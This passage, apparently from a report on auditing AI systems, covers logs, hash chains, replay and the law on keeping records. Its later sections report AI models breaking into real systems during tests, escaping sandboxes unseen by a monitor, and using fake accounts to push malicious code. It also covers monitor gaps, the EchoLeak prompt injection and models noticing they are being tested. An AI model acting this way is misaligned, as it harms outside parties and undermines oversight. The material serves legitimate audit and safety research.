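Vendors also leave things out on purpose. METR, the evaluation group that tested Anthropic's monitoring in March, has compared private versions of Anthropic's risk reports with the public versions. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, as Anthropic had said, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because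 of the safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

The private version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one, and these examples led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The public version did disclose weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring. According to ai.rud.is, it listed how much internal traffic each monitor read. The monitor that saw both prompts and outputs read 25% of the tool calls with significant effects from common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other traffic in which models used tools. At the lower rate, if a model misbehaved in ten separate exchanges, the monitor would have about a 2% chance of reading at least one of them. Anthropic also publicly acknowledged that the monitoring could be disabled in simple ways, but it described them only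 in the private version, to keep them out of search engines and training data.

Withholding details for security is sensible, since a model could learn from a published list of weak points. But most of the details withheld for that reason will be weaknesses, so the public version makes the safety layer look stronger than it is, even if every sentence is true. An auditor who can see only public documents should assume that they overstate the layer's strength.

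Jurkovic and colleagues describe the October review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal report, so they compared one company document with another and did not inspect the monitoring. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

METR had much better access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. This time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers. Although the assessment does not concern a safety layer, it offers a rare chance to compare the wording of the public and private versions of the August report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version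 described the research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and described it as plausible that the company had exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public wording was defensible, but it would have given readers the wrong impression of how close the speedup was to a factor of two.

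METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and judged that the company had generally represented the evidence clearly. In May, METR (2026) found that another report's section on automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. Outside reviewers can evidently improve a vendor's documents. But Brundage and colleagues warn that the public can rarely tell whether a company has softened or withheld a negative finding, and METR could compare the public and private versions only because Anthropic was willing to share the private one.

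### The supplier's error records in the Horizon case

The most damaging records about a system may be those its supplier wrote for internal use. Britain's Post Office ran its branches on Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office held the sub-postmaster who ran the branch responsible. It prosecuted hundreds of sub-postmasters and insisted for years that Horizon was robust.

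Fujitsu's support staff recorded faults in the Post Office's Horizon system in a Known Error Log, which described recurring problems and how to deal with them, and in separate tickets, called PEAKs, on individual incidents. When more than 500 claimants sued in *Bates v Post Office*, the Post Office resisted handing over the log, disputing its relevance and arguing that it belonged to Fujitsu. The claimants eventually obtained both sets of records, and their computing expert used them to trace bugs that had altered branch accounts.

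One bug appeared in 2015 at a branch serving Dalmellington in Scotland. A sub-postmaster was recording an £8,000 cash delivery when the screen seemed to stick, so they pressed the enter key several more times. Horizon recorded the delivery four times, which made the branch appear to be £24,000 short. Fujitsu then searched its data and found 112 similar duplicates at 88 branches over five years. The Post Office had also denied that Fujitsu could change branch accounts remotely, but it could. In December 2019, the High Court found that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust".

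The sub-postmasters could not have discovered this from a manual or their own screens. The Post Office was like an AI deployer that repeats its vendor's assurances, except that it also had strong reasons not to check them.

For an AI safety layer, the equivalent records are bug reports, customer complaints about wrongful blocks, engineers' discussions of threshold changes, and tickets closed without a fix. The tenant's auditor should request these records for the vendor's filter for the weeks around 9 March. A ticket from 6 March that reads "new threshold is deleting abuse victims' messages" would nearly settle the case. If there are no tickets, the auditor still has to find out whether anyone was recording the filter's errors that week, because Anthropic's contractor traffic would also have produced an empty file.

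## Inference logs: what must be recorded and how it can be trusted

A support ticket could show that the vendor's filter was deleting abuse victims' messages in the week of 9 March, but not that it deleted the tenant's. The auditor needs the inference log to establish that, and the log must record every step between the tenant's question and the answer she saw. A log that holds only the question, the answer and the time gives the auditor little more than a screenshot would.

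### The fields of one record

The middle column shows what the tenant's record might contain if the filter caused the wrong answer.

| Field | In the tenant's record | What stays undecided without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time and place | 9 March, 10:42:07, request 58213, server 3 | Which server answered, and so whose copy of the rules to check |
| Assembled prompt | The full text the deployer sent to the vendor | Whether the limit in it was $2,000 or $2,400 |
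| Versions | Model release, rule bundle 4be1c07, filter version | Which copies of the software to examine |
| Settings | Temperature (the amount of randomness) and seed (the number that starts the random choices) | Whether the same text could easily have produced another answer |
| Retrieved documents | Two paragraphs of the city's guidance on rent | Whether the search supplied an outdated page |
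| Tool calls and results | Tenancy lookup: found, partner earns $1,900 | Whether a lookup failed or really found nothing |
| Filter decisions | Third sentence deleted, violence score 0.74 | Whether the filter or the model lost the news that the partner had left |
| Recorded reasoning | "Household income is $4,100" | Whether the model added his wages or misread the limit |
| Output | The model's draft and the text on the tenant's screen | Whether a later check spoiled a correct draft |
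| Human actions | No caseworker opened the case | Whether a person confirmed the refusal |

Suppose the deployer hands over every field except the filter decisions. The auditor sees the tenant's whole message, a prompt that includes it, the correct limit and an answer that counts the partner's wages. The filter may have deleted the sentence about the threat, or the model may have overlooked it. The auditor can't tell which, because only the vendor has the text as it stood after the filter acted.

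If the log contains only what the model received and omits the tool's own result, "no tenancy found" could mean that the lookup timed out or that the tenant wasn't in the city's database.

Engineers may forget the last row of the table because it doesn't concern software. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough for high-risk work that people and AI share, because many serious failures come from confusion over who was supposed to check what. If a caseworker saw the tenant's refusal and clicked "approve", the city has a problem with both its supervision and its chatbot.

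### What an agent's record adds

An AI agent acts through tools, often over many steps, so its log has to cover more. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses the possible causes of an incident to determine what to record. "System factors" are faults in how the developer built the agent, such as bad training data, a poor system prompt or errors in the code around the model. "Contextual factors" arise in a particular use, such as an unclear request, a tool that doesn't respond or a web page with hidden instructions. "Cognitive errors" are the agent's failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly, although the term doesn't imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

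They then match each kind of record to the causes it can help identify. The user's prompts and the material the agent retrieved help identify only contextual factors, and logs from the surrounding code help identify only system factors. The model's reasoning, its actions and the log's metadata, such as times and identifiers, help identify all three. A company that discloses only the conversation and the retrieved pages therefore leaves out most of the evidence about its own product.

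Ezell and colleagues want developers to record a tool's error codes, how the agent got access to it, and its state before, during and after use. If the benefits chatbot could file applications, a log entry reading "form submitted" wouldn't show that the form already listed the partner when the chatbot opened it. Even a full activity log may omit some facts. For example, an agent's browser log may consist of snapshots, which won't show that the user accepted a data policy in an earlier session.

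Their example of what happens without such records is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot disclose confidential data without any action by the user. Microsoft fixed the flaw and described the attack in public advisories. From these, Ezell and colleagues could not tell whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden commands for a request from its user, or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. They also couldn't judge whether the fix was adequate. They say an investigator would need records including the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts, the reasoning and the outputs.

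The model's recorded reasoning is one of the least dependable fields in the log, though it is the most tempting to rely on. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that a model's written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced its answer. In the tenant's case, the line "Household income is $4,100" would be a very good lead, but the auditor should test it by removing the partner's wages and checking whether the answer changes.

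### Testing a log for completeness

A log can omit important events even if every entry is accurate. GOV.UK Chat, for instance, saves a question only after it has passed the personal-data check. To measure coverage, the auditor needs a list of events from a source other than the log, such as tenants' screenshots, caseworkers' notes or the auditor's own test messages. The auditor then picks events from that list at random and checks whether each one appears in the log.

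Suppose the log contains 95 out of 100. The best estimate of coverage is 95%, but another sample would probably give a slightly different figure. A standard 95% confidence interval, due to the statistician Edwin Wilson, is

( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* )

With *p* = 0.95, *n* = 100 and *z* = 1.96, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 89% to 98% (0.888 to 0.978). If the chatbot handled 200,000 requests in March, the log could be missing about 4,000 to 22,000 of them. Even a result of 100 out of 100 would show only, with 95% confidence, that coverage was above about 97%.

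The five missing events deserve more attention than the percentage. If they have nothing in common, the server may be losing a few records at random. If all five were timeouts, the software probably writes a record only after it has produced an answer, so the log omits the failures the auditor wants to find. The estimate also applies only to the kind of event on the list, so a sample of complaints measures only how well the log covers people who complained.

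Other checks take less work. If the software numbers requests consecutively, a jump from 58212 to 58214 means that a record is missing. The auditor can also compare the total in the log with the number of requests billed, if the vendor's invoice states it. The auditor should also trace some entries in the other direction, from the log to an outside source, because the first test can't detect invented records.

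### Testing integrity with a hash chain

The auditor also has to know whether anyone has changed the log since the software wrote it. A hash chain makes changes detectable by including each record's hash in the calculation of the next:

*hᵢ* = H( *hᵢ₋₁* followed by record *i* )

H is a hash function such as SHA-256. Here are four records with invented hashes, cut to four characters:

| Record | Content | Previous hash | Hash |
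|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tenant's message arrives | 0000 | a41f |
| 2 | Tenancy lookup times out | a41f | 7c02 |
| 3 | Model answers "not eligible" | 7c02 | e95b |
| 4 | Tenant receives the answer | e95b | 30d8 |

Someone at the deployer later changes record 2 to "no tenancy found". When the auditor recomputes its hash, the result is b6e1 instead of the stored 7c02, which reveals the change. If that person has also replaced the stored 7c02 with b6e1, the mismatch appears at record 3, because its hash was computed from 7c02. To hide the change, they have to recompute every later hash as well.

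A computer can do that in an instant, so a chain that stays entirely in the deployer's hands proves very little. Giving the latest hash to an outsider provides the protection. If the auditor or a public log already holds 30d8, the final hash of the rewritten chain won't match it, and the deployer can't explain the difference away. The outsider's copy protects only the records that came before it. If the deployer sends a hash every midnight, someone can still rewrite that day's records, or delete the last few, before then. Still, a daily hash costs almost nothing, and a city could easily require it in a contract.

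Privacy law may require a company to delete a user's message, which would break a simple chain. The usual solution is to store the message separately and put only its hash in the chain, so that the company can delete the message without breaking the chain. The company should add a long random number to each message before hashing it, and delete the number along with the message. Otherwise anyone could recover a short entry such as "$2,200" by hashing every likely income until one matched.

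A chain can't reveal that an entry was false when the software wrote it. If the deployer's code records every timeout as "no tenancy found", the chain will preserve the error. The risk is greater where an agent can write to its own log, and the 2026 Hugging Face incident involved falsified records. The best protection is a second record from a system that the logging software can't alter. In the tenant's case, the city's database should have its own log of queries, which the auditor can use to check whether the lookup finished.

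### Testing the selection

An auditor seldom gets a whole log, so the auditor has to ask who chose the extract and what search they used. Suppose the deployer provides every chat from March that contains the phrase "not eligible". The deployer ran this search in good faith, but it misses tenants who were told only "you don't qualify" or "your income is too high".

The auditor should ask for the exact query, the dates and servers it covered, and the number of records it searched and returned. The auditor can then sample the records the search left out. Suppose the search returned 300 wrongful refusals and left out 50,000 other chats. The auditor reads 400 of those chats at random and finds four more wrongful refusals, or 1%. That suggests about 500 among the 50,000, with a 95% interval of roughly 200 to 1,300, so the search may well have missed more cases than it found.

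### How long companies keep logs, and what EU law will require

These tests work only if the log still exists. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Under a 30-day rule, the vendor would delete its copy of the tenant's request around 8 April. Some customers have zero-retention agreements, under which the vendor normally stores nothing. Ezell and colleagues concede that a full investigation may then be impossible. They recommend strict limits on who can have such an agreement, and longer storage where incidents are more likely or more serious, such as when an agent helps with financial decisions. A deployer with a zero-retention agreement can still keep its own log, but there may be no record of what the vendor's filter did.

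The EU's AI Act will require logs for "high-risk" systems. If the tenant's city were in the EU, its chatbot would probably count as high-risk, because Annex III of the Act includes systems that public authorities use to assess who qualifies for public assistance. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and help monitor it in use.

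Article 12 lists minimum fields for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those logs must contain the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For all other systems, as appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes, the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. A provider of a benefits chatbot could therefore argue that it complies without saving the assembled prompt. The better reading seems to be that the prompt must be saved, because nobody can identify a risk from a log that omits the text the model acted on. But a provider has little reason to adopt that reading voluntarily.

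Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces the duty on providers to keep logs under their control for at least six months, and the European Commission's *Article 26* contains the same minimum for deployers. Other laws, particularly data protection law, can change this period. The two articles bind the chatbot's builder, as provider, and the city, as deployer, but they don't require the vendor of the underlying model to keep its filter's log. However, Article 25 requires the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs, and the provider could use that agreement to demand the filter's records.

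None of these logging duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, left the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26 alone but set new dates:

| System | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III, such as public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems connected with regulated products in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already in use before those dates | Only after a significant change in design |
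| Systems intended for public authorities, even if already in use | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

A city that starts using a benefits chatbot in November 2027 and doesn't change its design could therefore have until August 2030 to comply. The amendments also let the EU's AI Office order companies under its supervision to keep relevant data, but an order can't recover data that a company has already deleted.

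### The ChatGPT logs: privacy against evidence

The largest public dispute over AI logs began when The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for using its articles to train models. The Times and other news publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs to find out how often it reproduced their work. Meanwhile, OpenAI was deleting some chats, including ones that users had deleted or marked as temporary. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be ..." (quoted in a later motion by the publishers, News Plaintiffs, 2026).

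Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the publishers' request inappropriate and promised to fight any demand that compromised users' privacy. His objection had some force, because the order overrode a choice users had made, and nearly all of them had nothing to do with the lawsuit. But storing a chat is a smaller intrusion than letting a stranger read it, and the chat must still exist if a court is to decide later who may read it. OpenAI's duty to save new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but it had to keep what it had already saved under the order.

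The parties then disputed who could see the logs. The publishers had asked for 120 million chats and accepted 20 million as a first step. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reported that OpenAI drew this sample at random from chats dated December 2022 to November 2024, and that business and API customers were not affected. OpenAI then resisted handing over the whole sample. In a letter to the judge, OpenAI (2025) proposed to pick out potentially relevant chats itself, partly by n-gram matching, which looks for runs of words that also appear in another text. This would have let OpenAI choose the evidence to be used against it. N-gram matching would also find copied sentences but could miss close paraphrases.

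Wang rejected the proposal and ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million chats with identifying details removed. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders in January 2026, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. OpenAI had objected that the demand "disregards long-standing privacy protections", while the News Plaintiffs (2025) called the privacy argument a pretext. LexisNexis quotes Wang's answer that the case had "multiple layers of protection". These included the removal of identifying details, the reduction from tens of billions of chats to 20 million, and a court order restricting who could see them.

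Removing personal details can also remove the evidence. OpenAI used an AI tool to redact the sample it delivered in December 2025, which contained more than 19 billion redactions, nearly a thousand per chat. At a hearing in January, Wang called the data "unusable", and a week later OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions. An auditor and the company should agree on the redaction rules and test them on a few hundred records before the company processes millions.

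The publishers also allege that OpenAI went on deleting chats after the May order and replaced about a tenth of the chats chosen for the sample, some because it had deleted them and others because of a processing error. They say this left too few chats in which ChatGPT had fetched news articles from the web. If the missing chats were unusual, fault rates estimated from the sample would be wrong, and even a much larger sample with the same gap wouldn't correct them. A larger sample reduces only random error, which is already small here. Among 20 million random chats, a fault that occurs once in 100,000 would appear about 200 times, give or take 28.

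An auditor should ask which searches of its logs a company has already run, as well as which ones it could run. OpenAI told the court in May 2025 that it had no mechanism for searching a large set of chats for specific content. The News Plaintiffs allege that a company witness contradicted this in April 2026, and that OpenAI had already run such searches for its own purposes.

In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million chats and told the two sides to agree on how to protect users' privacy, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026). In July, the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI by barring it from relying on the 20 million chats and instructing the jury that the logs show, or would have shown, substantial copying. OpenAI replied in August that the publishers were trying to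 "rewrite history" and avoid proving their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). The court had not ruled on the motion as of mid-August.

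## Replay environments: running a past event again

Even a complete and accurate log records only one run. It can show that the model received the right limit and still turned the tenant away, but not how often the model would do that or whether removing one rule would have prevented it. To find out, the auditor has to run the event again on an isolated copy of the system.

### What the companies must keep

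A replay needs the actual versions that ran on 9 March, and the log records only their names. If the vendor has deleted the filter release used that day, the auditor can't rerun it from the release number alone.

| Item | For the tenant's event | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model snapshot, an exact copy of the weights | The release that answered on 9 March | A newer release may never make the mistake |
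| Rules | Bundle 4be1c07 and the code that assembles the prompt | The auditor can rerun the saved prompt but can't see what a changed rule would have done to it |
| Filters | The vendor's filter, set to act above 0.7 | The model reads a sentence that the filter had deleted |
| Settings | Temperature and the maximum length of a reply | Wrong answers become more or less common |
| Random seed | The seed saved with the tenant's request | The auditor can't repeat the same random choices |
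| Retrieved data | The city's guidance as it read that morning | The search finds a page that someone has since corrected |
| Tool responses | The result of the tenancy lookup, or its timeout | A lookup that failed in March now succeeds |
| Serving software | The program that ran the model, and the type of chip | Small differences in arithmetic change the words |

The auditor also has to set the copy's clock to 9 March, because the prompt may include the date and the limit had changed eight days earlier.

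Ezell and colleagues recommend that every incident report give the exact model and system version, and settings such as temperature and seed. They also want developers to keep a change log for each new model version, and reports to link to archived copies of a tool's public documentation from the time of the incident. Some details, such as browser settings or installed software, are available only from the user, so they suggest that developers ask users to volunteer them when something goes wrong. For severe incidents, they think investigators may need access to the original model version in its original runtime environment, either on the company's premises or through a special interface with technical support.

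### Exact, statistical and counterfactual replay

In an exact replay, the auditor supplies the same text, seed and software and expects the same output. If the output matches, the copy is probably faithful and the log probably accurate. But an exact replay of the tenant's chat would only produce "not eligible" again, without explaining why.

A statistical replay runs the event many times with different seeds and counts the results. If the chatbot wrongly refuses the tenant in 1 run out of 200, she was unlucky, and the city may have few other cases to look for. If it refuses her in 150, anyone who sent a similar message was probably refused too.

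Counterfactual replay is the type that can identify a cause. It changes one thing, such as a rule or a sentence in the message, and compares the results with those of the unchanged version.

The auditor can also start a replay partway through. Suppose an agent takes ten steps and then files the wrong form. The auditor keeps the first three recorded steps and lets the agent continue from there a hundred times, then repeats this keeping the first four steps, the first five, and so on. If the agent files the wrong form in 5% of runs that keep six steps but 90% of runs that keep seven, step seven deserves a close look.

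### Why the same prompt can produce different words

A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the software normally picks one partly at random. At a temperature of 0, the software always takes the token with the highest score instead. The same prompt often still produces different replies at this setting, although in theory the reply should always be the same.

The underlying reason is rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps only three significant digits adds 4 to 1,230, gets 1,234 and stores 1,230. If it adds another 4, it again stores 1,230. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,230 + 8 = 1,238, which it stores as 1,240.

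*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, argues that the parallel design of graphics chips isn't the main reason a language model can give different outputs for the same input. Many engineers had blamed that design because a chip's cores may finish their work in a different order each time. But repeating one large multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip gave exactly the same result every time.

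The main cause is the number of other people using the service. A server handles several requests together in a batch, and to save time its software splits the sums differently for small and large batches. The exact words the tenant received can therefore depend on how busy the server was at 10:42, even though nothing from other users' messages enters her reply. Nobody outside the company could reconstruct how busy the server was from the prompt and settings.

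Thinking Machines asked the open model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of 0, with replies of 1,000 tokens. The model produced 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City", and small differences like this one made the texts increasingly different.

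The fix was to make the order of addition the same for every batch size. For example, one step of the calculation adds up a long list in pieces. The usual software chooses the number of pieces based on how much of the chip is idle, while the modified software always uses pieces of the same length. With the fix, all 1,000 replies were identical.

The modified software made the server slower. In a separate test with a smaller model on one chip, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with the usual software, 55 seconds with the first modified version and 42 seconds after one part was improved. Thinking Machines had not put much effort into speed, so the slowdown could probably be reduced. A vendor might not accept a 60% slowdown for all its customers, but it could offer the slower mode for decisions about benefits or medical care.

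The fix doesn't guarantee the same result on a different chip or software version, which is why the table above includes serving software. Rounding can change a word only when the two leading candidates have nearly equal scores. If the model strongly favoured "not eligible", a busy server would not have changed the decision, though it might have changed the wording.

### Checking that a logged answer came from the stated model

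The auditor can also use a replay to test the log's accuracy. A hash chain can't detect an entry that was false when it was written, but the auditor can run the logged prompt and reply through the model named in the log and check whether that model could plausibly have produced the reply.

*TOPLOC* (2025) describes one method, in which the provider saves a compact fingerprint of the model's activations as the model generates text. The auditor later runs the same model over the recorded text and compares the fingerprints, allowing for small rounding differences. Each 32 tokens need 258 bytes, so the fingerprint of a 200-token reply is under two kilobytes. In the paper's tests, the method detected every unauthorized change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, with no false alarms.

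Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, point out that a dishonest provider could write any reply, run the correct model over it and save the resulting fingerprint, which would pass. The fingerprint proves only that the model could have processed the text, not that the model wrote it. They also found the method's single fixed threshold too coarse for minor changes in precision.

Their alternative, Token-DiFR, uses the random seed. In the common sampling method they study, the software turns the seed into one random number for each possible token, adds it to the model's score and picks the token with the highest total. An auditor with the same model and seed can repeat this at every position in the reply and compute

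gap = max over *i* of (*ℓᵢ* + *T* × *gᵢ*) − (*ℓₜ* + *T* × *gₜ*)

Here *ℓᵢ* is the model's score for token *i*, *gᵢ* is that token's random number, *T* is the temperature and *t* is the token in the log. Suppose the temperature is 1, "eligible" has a score of 4.0 and a random number of 0.3, and "ineligible" has a score of 3.1 and a random number of 0.9. The totals are 4.3 and 4.0, so the software should have picked "eligible". If the log contains "ineligible", the gap is 0.3.

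With an honest provider, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Large or frequent differences suggest a different model, different settings or an altered reply. Quantization, a common shortcut, stores the weights with less precision to save money. The method detected a severe form of it almost perfectly from 300 tokens of output, but subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000. Checking a reply takes less compute than generating it, because the model can process the finished text all at once instead of one token at a time.

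The auditor needs the weights, so for a closed model only the vendor can run the check or let someone else do it. The provider also has to record the seed and disclose how its software uses it. At a temperature of 0 no seed is needed, and anyone with an open model's weights can spot-check a company that hosts it, but a dishonest host could run the proper model only for requests at that setting. When the auditor's chips differed from the provider's, the method could not reliably tell a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 for one of the three models. Karvonen and colleagues did not test the method with speculative decoding, a widely used way to speed up replies by having a small model draft words for a larger one.

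The model's reply to the tenant may be only 60 tokens long, too short to reveal a subtle fault, but a sentence missing from the prompt could have a larger effect. The auditor could run the check once with the tenant's whole message and once without the sentence about the threat. If the logged reply fits only the shortened message, the filter probably deleted the sentence before the model saw it. This test would be valuable if the vendor had lost its filter records, but less useful if the vendor was hiding them, since the vendor would also control the weights and the seed.

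### Removing one rule: 60 refusals against 4

Suppose the bundle contains the instruction "If a tenant's account differs from the city's household record, rely on the record." It looks sensible because people sometimes misreport their income. The city's record still lists the partner, so the auditor suspects that this instruction made the model count his wages.

The auditor runs the tenant's chat 200 times with the instruction and 200 times without it, keeping everything else the same. The chatbot wrongly refuses the tenant in 60 runs with the instruction and 4 without it.

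difference = 60/200 − 4/200 = 0.30 − 0.02 = 0.28

standard error = √(0.30 × 0.70/200 + 0.02 × 0.98/200) ≈ 0.034

The instruction raises the rate of wrong refusals by 28 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 21 to 35 points (0.28 ± 1.96 × 0.034). With only 20 runs of each kind, the same rates would give an interval of roughly 7 to 49 points.

The difference is too large for chance to be a plausible explanation, so this is strong evidence that the instruction causes wrong refusals when someone sends this message to this version of the system. The auditor should still alternate the two kinds of run, in case the server's behavior changes during the test, and should also try replacing the instruction with a harmless sentence of the same length. Deleting the instruction shortens the prompt, and if the software had been cutting the prompt to fit, the deletion could bring back another line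 that actually caused the change.

The result doesn't show how often the instruction harms other tenants, whose messages and records differ. It also doesn't show that the city should delete the instruction. Without it, the chatbot might approve people who misreport their income, and the auditor would need another set of runs to find out.

The cause of the single refusal on 9 March is harder to identify. The instruction didn't make that refusal inevitable, because the chatbot answered correctly in 140 of the 200 runs that included the instruction. The chatbot also sometimes refuses her without it.

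Wrong refusals occur in 30 of every 100 runs with the instruction and about 2 of every 100 without it, so at most 2 of the 30 would have happened anyway. At least 28 of the 30, or 93%, therefore depended on the instruction. Because there were only four refusals in the runs without the instruction, the true minimum could be as low as about 82%.

An auditor could reasonably write that the instruction probably caused the tenant's refusal, but only if the replay matches the original event. If the lookup timed out on 9 March and the auditor replayed a successful one, the 93% applies to conditions that did not occur. The auditor also needs to confirm from the log that the instruction was in the tenant's prompt.

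If the company had saved the tenant's seed, the auditor could rerun the event with that seed and without the instruction. A changed answer would suggest that the instruction mattered, but in a close case almost any edit, even an extra comma, might change the answer. The auditor should first try a dozen trivial edits with the same seed. If none of them changes the answer but removing the instruction does, there is much stronger evidence that the instruction affected that event.

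Replay is cheap for a chatbot. If each run uses 5,000 tokens at $3 per million, 400 runs cost $6. For an agent that uses 5 million tokens on a long task, the same 400 runs would cost $6,000, and some of those tasks take all day. The number of runs also grows quickly if the auditor suspects that several causes acted together. Testing every combination of five suspected causes takes 32 versions of the system, or 6,400 runs at 200 per version. A sensible auditor would start with about 30 runs per version and spend the rest of the budget on the differences that look real.

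### Retired models and changed databases

Vendors withdraw old models to free up chips for new ones. If an auditor starts work in December on a chat from March, the model used may no longer be available, and replaying the chat on its successor shows only how the successor behaves. The deployer may not know which model it was using. Vendors often offer both a general name, which points to the current version, and a dated name, which points to one fixed version. If the deployer logged only the general name, the log doesn't identify the version.

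Storing a model's weights takes few resources compared with keeping the model in service. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The promise is useful, but it doesn't give auditors a right to run those models, and a replay would also need the old filters and serving software. A company can also keep a model and refuse to let anyone query it, as the investigators at OpenAI found in August. A deployer can save a copy of an open model, but for a closed one, a city could require in its contract that the vendor keep each version runnable for as long as the deployer has to keep the logs.

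The model's environment changes too. By December the tenant's record may show that her partner has left, and the city may have rewritten its guidance. The usual solution is to give the model the recorded tool responses instead of letting it query the live database. This works as long as the model makes the same queries. If it takes a different step, perhaps by looking up the partner's new address, there is no recorded response. The auditor then needs a working copy of the database as it stood on 9 March, which a backup may provide. An agent that browsed the open web is harder to replay, because nobody has a backup of every page it might have visited.

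### When a replay could cause harm

A replayed chatbot produces text, but a replayed agent might send emails, move money or attack a computer. The auditor has to cut the agent off from the real world and check that the separation works.

Calling an environment a simulation is no substitute for checking that it is one. In four cases described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Claude models broke into the systems of real outside organisations during security tests. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases. The fourth was found only when staff were collecting transcripts for METR.

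Monitoring the replay may not be enough either. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether models could escape simulated sandboxes (isolated environments) while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of all runs, and AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, so the 45% figure overstates the risk from an ordinary replay. Still, an auditor would be wise to physically disconnect the network where possible.

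AISI also had to investigate an incident of its own. In July 2026, it asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network as a security exercise. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, which was its usual practice at the time. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

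Nine out of 43 is 21%, so a single repeat of the exercise would have had about a 79% chance of showing nothing wrong. Repeating it with the internet connected would also have been reckless. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, instead built simulated copies of the exercise, observed how the model behaved in them and asked it what it was allowed to do.

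As in the original incident, the model often reasoned, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the simulation. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. An investigator could not have told from the log alone whether the model had made an honest mistake, because the log contained only the reasoning the model wrote at the time. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies.

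### Models that suspect a test

Another difficulty is that the model may recognise a simulated copy. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warned that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, reports that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

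A model that considers whether it is being tested doesn't necessarily act differently. Anthropic has a stricter measure, in which an investigator uses tools that read the model's internal state and a judge decides whether awareness of a test affected a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 met this standard in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of whether this awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much. An auditor would need that estimate to interpret a replay.

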